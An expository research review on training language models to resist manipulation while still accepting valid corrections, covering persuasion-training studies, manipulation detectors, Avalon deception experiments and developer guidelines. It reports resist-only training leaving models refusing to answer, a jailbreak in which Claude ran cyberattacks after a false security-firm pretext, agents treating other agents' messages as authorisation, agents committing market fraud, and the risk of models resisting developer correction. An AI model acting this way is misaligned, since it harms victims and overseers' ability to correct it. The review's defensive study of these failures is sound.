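Warnings and instructions mostly changed how readily models gave in, but did less to improve their judgement. Training alters the model itself, so it might do better. There is plenty of room for improvement. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), one casually confident style of disagreement changed models' answers 84.5% of the time, making some right answers wrong as well as correcting wrong ones. Rewarding a model for keeping its answer when challenged could reduce this, but it can also teach the model to ignore people who are right.

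### Balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, rewarded models both for resisting persuasion and for accepting it. Their training examples come from debates about trivia between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first answers alone, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. The models then take turns as persuader and target. The researchers prompt the persuader to use logic, emotion or credibility, and the target to be accepting or resistant, and they generate a separate reply for each prompt, so the debate branches. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

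Each turn then gets a score:

score = (1 if the turn's answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies to it

A turn's score includes the scores of the replies that follow it, so the turn gets credit for every right answer further along its branch. Suppose one model has correctly answered "Shirley Bassey" and the other argues for Paul McCartney. If the first model keeps its answer and the next two replies also give Bassey, its turn scores 3. If it gives in and the branch ends there, its turn scores 0. Preference training makes a model more likely to produce the higher-scoring of two such replies. When the model's first answer was wrong, the same method usually favours giving in.

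The debates produced more examples of models rightly resisting persuasion than rightly accepting it, so the researchers discarded some of the resisting examples to even the numbers. They also trained comparison models on only one kind of example. In half of the test dialogues, someone tried to talk the model out of a right answer, and in the other half, someone offered it the right answer when it was wrong. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the two that held the debates.

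| Training | Holds a right answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training improved both scores, which could not happen if the model had only become more or less willing to yield. If every failure to keep a correct answer counts as yielding, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.4 to 1.3.

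Oddly, a model trained only to resist held firm less often than the untrained one, probably because some of the training runs had gone wrong and left the model refusing to answer questions at all. In the two smaller models, resist-only training at least doubled how often they kept right answers, but it cut how often they accepted corrections by about two-thirds.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also challenged the models with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which offers no argument or rival answer. This cut the untrained 70B model's accuracy from 73% to 40%, but left the balanced model's accuracy at 73%. It was their closest test of an unfamiliar tactic, though the tactic is not subtle. The balanced model's accuracy also barely rose, even though a user who questions a wrong answer is giving the model a useful hint.

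In another test, a persuader argued for false claims over several rounds. The untrained 70B model adopted 61% of them, the accept-only version 86%, and the balanced version 23%. But the persuader used logical arguments, one of the three styles in the training debates, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer to new questions than to new tactics.

The training also made accuracy depend less on which model answered first when the 70B model was paired with a weaker 8B model. The pair discussed questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. When neither model had balanced training, their average accuracy after discussion was 78.5% if the 8B model answered first and 73.2% if the 70B model did. With a balanced 70B model, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%.

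### What the balanced model learned

To find out what made a balanced model change its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took six measurements for each decision by the 8B version. Two of them, the probabilities the model assigned to its original answer and to the rival one, correctly predicted whether it switched in 95.9% of cases. Using all six raised this to 96.4%. The model switched when it considered the rival answer more likely. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference, so bluffing would do little to sway this model.

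The result would mean less if the model could see the debate when it assigned the probabilities, because the persuader's argument could already have affected them. Taken at face value, the result shows topic knowledge rather than persuasion knowledge, because the model compared two answers and had little need to consider who was speaking or why. Comparing answers works well for trivia because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce.

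This training would help an agent much less if it were choosing between two unfamiliar boiler repair firms. Neither firm's claims would be much more probable than the other's, so the agent would tend to choose the firm with the more plausible story. It would also respond the same way to the honest and dishonest doctors who use identical words. Knowing how the hospital pays each doctor would help, but the persuaders in the training debates had nothing to gain, so the model had no chance to learn that a persuader's incentives matter.

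### Questions the model cannot answer

A later study, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what happens when a model can't judge the content. It compared resist-only and balanced training on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,300 multiple-choice questions on professional subjects such as law and health, and 946 on safety, each with a single safe answer. Half of the questions were for training and half for testing. Before training, the model answered 37% of the professional questions and 72% of the safety questions correctly.

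After the model gave its first answer, a persuader sent it three messages. They argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The messages appealed to evidence, logic, experts, institutions, hope or fear, or just repeated the answer. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Questions | Training | Accepts corrections (H) | Gives up right answers (F) | d′ |
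|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | None | 99% | 97% | 0.4 |
| | Resist-only | 14% | 7% | 0.4 |
| | Balanced | 89% | 74% | 0.6 |
| Safety | None | 72% | 94% | −1.0 |
| | Resist-only | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| | Balanced | 70% | 14% | 1.6 |

On professional questions, a model that had accepted nearly every attempt to persuade it rejected almost all of them after resist-only training, but its judgement was as poor as before. Balanced training improved its judgement only slightly, and the model still gave up about three-quarters of its right answers. This would be expected if balanced training teaches a model to compare answers, because this model lacked the knowledge to compare them well on most of the questions.

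The safety results are far better, probably because safe answers are easier to recognise. A model can learn to prefer the harmless option whoever is arguing for it. The untrained model gave up safe answers more readily than it accepted them, which is why its d′ was negative. The 70% figure is less certain than the others because, after balanced training, the model got 89% of the safety questions right at the first attempt, leaving only about 50 wrong answers to correct.

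Tan and colleagues split their data by question, and the same seven kinds of message appear in both training and testing. The results therefore don't show how the balanced model would respond to other kinds of message.

### Training small detectors

Developers can also train a separate detector that reads the messages an agent receives and flags manipulation. Gao and colleagues trained detectors with only a few billion parameters, using a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, as the teacher. The teacher first created extra training dialogues by recombining pairs that had the same label, manipulative or not. In 186 of 200 new dialogues, most evaluators thought the label still fitted.

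The teacher then wrote explanations for the small models to learn from. It is fairly easy to explain why a dialogue is manipulative, for instance by pointing to a guilt trip. But explanations of why a dialogue is innocent tend to just list what is missing (no threats, no guilt trips), which teaches a model very little. The teacher therefore also wrote faulty explanations, such as one accusing an innocent speaker of a guilt trip, and commented on what was wrong with them.

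Gao and colleagues first trained the small models to correct faulty explanations, write sound ones and give a verdict, all at once. They then dropped the corrections, and finally the explanations, leaving only the verdict. Learning to rebut false accusations seems to have helped, since one model trained without that task had a false alarm rate of 62% on dialogues from web videos, up from about 46%.

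The table shows the effect of the whole method on Phi-3.5-Mini. The first figure is the share of manipulative dialogues the model flagged, and the second is the share of honest ones it wrongly flagged, calculated from the scores and test-set counts.

| Phi-3.5-Mini | Film scripts | Web videos | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94% / 83% | 95% / 84% | 70% / 67% |
| After training | 86% / 44% | 83% / 23% | 80% / 4% |

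After training, the detector missed somewhat more manipulation in films and videos but wrongly flagged far fewer honest speakers. It was clearly better overall, and on web videos it was much better than GPT-5 Chat, which flagged most of the honest dialogues.

These scores may not carry over to new tactics, because each detector's training and test dialogues came from the same source. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers did worse on kinds of disclosure that were not in their training data. An agent that relied on such a detector would also have to decide what to do about a flagged message, because a doctor's message about a genuine deadline might well be flagged too.

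### Connecting tactics with motives

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to teaching persuasion knowledge as Friestad and Wright described it, because its training material connects what people say with why they say it. The material consists of 250 games of Avalon, in which two of the five players are secretly "evil". The group sends teams on missions, which an evil team member can sabotage, and the three good players try to identify the evil ones.

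Language models wrote nearly all the dialogue, using 37 tactics. Some are deceptive, such as cherry-picking and reverse accusations, and others are honest, such as sharing evidence. For every round, a model also wrote out a good player's reasoning, including the case for and against each of the other players, how suspicious each one is, and what the strongest suspects want people to believe. For example, if a two-person mission fails and one of the pair says it is too early to blame anybody, the reasoning might include the point that a saboteur would gain from the delay.

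The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games and kept 25 for testing. They first trained the model to imitate the written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for naming the right players, among other things. The best version named both evil players and no one else in 18 of the 25 test games, compared with 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16.

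It isn't clear how much the tactic labels contributed. Versions trained on the reasoning without the labels solved 16 games on average over three runs, while the best version had only one run. The choice of rewards mattered more. An earlier set of rewards favored complete reasoning instead of the accurate reasoning favored by the later set. With the earlier set, the version with tactic labels solved only 12 games, the same as before training.

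The results were weaker on 20 games that people had played. The best version solved 35% of these, while the untrained model solved 20% with the same prompt and 40% with a different one. Trained detectors found more of the evil players in individual rounds, but with the earlier rewards, the practice stage also made them name more suspects per round. That does little harm in a game where two players in five are deceivers, but it would be a nuisance in a customer-service agent whose customers are nearly all honest.

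The 25 test games draw on the same 37 tactics as the training games, and Saad and colleagues did not test their detectors outside Avalon. So there is no evidence yet that a model trained this way could recognise dishonesty in other settings, such as sales.

### Learning from having been deceived

People also learn from being fooled, and two experiments gave agents a similar chance to learn. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) placed agents running on Qwen3-4B in a simplified New York. In each round, 150 agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to steer them towards billboards, and no agent knew which group the others belonged to. The researchers then labelled whole journeys as desirable or undesirable, trained both groups on them and ran the simulation again.

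By the last round, the share of agents reaching their destinations had risen from 46% to 57%. Some of this may be chance, because it amounts to 17 more agents out of 150, and the share had fallen to 42% in an earlier round. The table shows how the agents responded to advice.

| | Rejects deceivers' advice | Rejects honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.5% | 88.2% |
| Last round | 92.7% | 83.5% |

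Sinha and colleagues say that the agents became better calibrated. The improvement was small (d′ rose from about 0.3 to 0.5), and the trained agents still rejected five out of every six honest suggestions. Because they ignored nearly everyone, their high resistance to deceivers is weak evidence of vigilance.

The share of agents that ended up at a billboard was about 76% both before training and in the last round. This share is a poor measure of deception because, across all rounds, half of the agents that never met a deceiver also ended up at a billboard. The deceivers adapted throughout, so the agents probably faced changing tactics, but the experiment did not compare familiar tactics with new ones.

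An agent can also learn without further training if it keeps notes. Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play Avalon repeatedly in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*. After each game, the agents learned who had been evil and wrote comments on one another, which they could read in later games. The evil side won 40 of 60 games with these notes and 48 of 60 without them. The notes may have helped the good players, but a difference of this size could also be chance, and the evil players had notes too. Win counts don't measure how often honest players were suspected.

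The notes gave players reputations, and the two best-regarded players joined about 46% more mission teams than the two worst-regarded. But the game assigned roles at random each time, so honesty in one game was no evidence of honesty in the next. One player, Bob, warned in the 35th game that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". How a particular player behaves when lying might still carry over between games. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil, but they wrote this after learning his role, so it may be hindsight.

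Agents seem to learn even less from experience in a market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports on buyers who deal repeatedly with experts who know better than they do what they need, as a mechanic does with a driver. The buyers chose mostly by price, although the experts earned more from some services than from others and so had a reason to recommend the wrong one. Fraud was common, and the buyers did not punish it enough to discourage it. Like the three-year-olds who kept trusting the tricky adult, they did not learn from being misled.

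### Practising persuasion

A model that learns to persuade might become better at noticing persuasion, because it would learn which arguments work and could recognise them when others use them. Research on children has not settled whether learning to persuade has this effect.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a language model to persuade using ideas from Bayesian persuasion, the economic study of how to influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose that 30% of a dealer's cars are good and that a buyer will take a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without more information, she buys nothing. The dealer then commissions an inspection that passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. Out of 100 cars, 30 good and 30 bad ones pass, so a car that passes is exactly 50% likely to be good, and she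 buys all 60. She knows how lax the inspection is and makes no mistake, but the dealer still gets the sales he wanted.

Cheng and You rewarded a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, when its messages moved another model towards a chosen opinion. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, including against targets not used in training. But the training target never changed, and the model was rewarded only for persuading others, not for detecting attempts to persuade it.

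A comparison between models gives little reason to expect that models that resist persuasion well will also be good at persuading. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four models try to persuade one another of false statements, such as that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to persuade, but it was not the best persuader. Its resistance may only reflect its greater knowledge of the facts, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

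No one seems to have directly tested whether practice at persuading improves a model's ability to detect manipulation. In a simple test, researchers could train one copy of a model to persuade and another on unrelated tasks, then compare how well the two tell honest persuaders from manipulative ones. Some of the manipulators should use tactics the first copy never practised. The test would also need questions on which neither copy knows the facts, because topic knowledge could otherwise hide any difference between them.

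### What developers write down

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should respond to attempts to persuade them. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat instructions in an email, a web page or a search result as information and not as commands. It also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, and more careful about requests to loosen a restriction than about requests to tighten one. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives no authority by default to instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool outputs.

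The extra care about loosening restrictions is sensible, because an impostor who makes a model stricter usually does less harm than one who makes it more permissive. But these rules mostly concern who may give the model instructions, and a false countdown on a shopping site isn't an instruction. An agent that treats the countdown as information has followed the guidelines, but it still has to work out whether the information is true and why the shop is displaying it.

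Evidence on whether models follow such guidance is indirect and mixed. Saad and colleagues cite an attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, before it published the current constitution. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm testing defences, and Claude carried out their cyberattacks. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, an agent likewise treated another agent's message as authorisation.

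Most of Basta and colleagues' customer-support agents never broke the rule about changing email addresses. However, their instructions included that rule, and models from DeepSeek and Meta followed it just as well as OpenAI's did. The result shows that models can follow a clear rule under pressure, but not that a developer's general guidelines make them do so. To show that the guidelines have this effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the relevant passages and compare the two.

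### Hard to persuade, hard to correct

A model that resists manipulation may also resist valid correction. This happened with the resist-only models, and it also happens with some models that were not trained to resist. On Tan and colleagues' safety questions, for example, GPT-4o gave up only 12% of its right answers but accepted only 26% of valid corrections.

However, a fall in the acceptance of corrections is not always a loss. Tan and colleagues also see stubbornness in GPT-4o's handling of professional questions, where it accepted 85% of corrections and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99%. But Llama accepted almost anything, giving up 97% of its right answers compared with GPT-4o's 51%, so its higher acceptance of corrections was worth little. GPT-4o was better at distinguishing valid corrections from misleading ones (a d′ of about 1.0 against 0.4).

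The more serious worry is that a model may resist correction by its developers. If it has picked up a harmful goal and learned to treat arguments against its goals as manipulation, explaining the problem to it may not help.

Developers don't have to persuade a model in order to correct it. They can change its instructions, retrain it or shut it down. The model only has to recognise who is entitled to do these things and not interfere. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude. Claude is meant to keep to a few absolute limits even when it can't answer an argument for crossing them. It is also meant not to undermine legitimate oversight, although it may say that it disagrees. Most of the customer-support agents behaved similarly, refusing unauthorised changes but carrying out verified ones.

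This reply is convincing for actions that somebody has the authority to approve. It doesn't help with factual corrections, because a user needs no special authority to point out a wrong date. The model has to consider the evidence, and resist-only training damaged its ability to do that. The reply also depends on a reliable way to verify who is giving the instructions, since a manipulator can claim to be the developer.

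Training a model to resist manipulation can also change its behaviour in ways developers didn't intend. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to make a model keep its correct answers, but in some runs it stopped answering questions. Developers should therefore check after this training that the model still accepts good evidence from users and obeys authorised instructions, including an instruction to stop.
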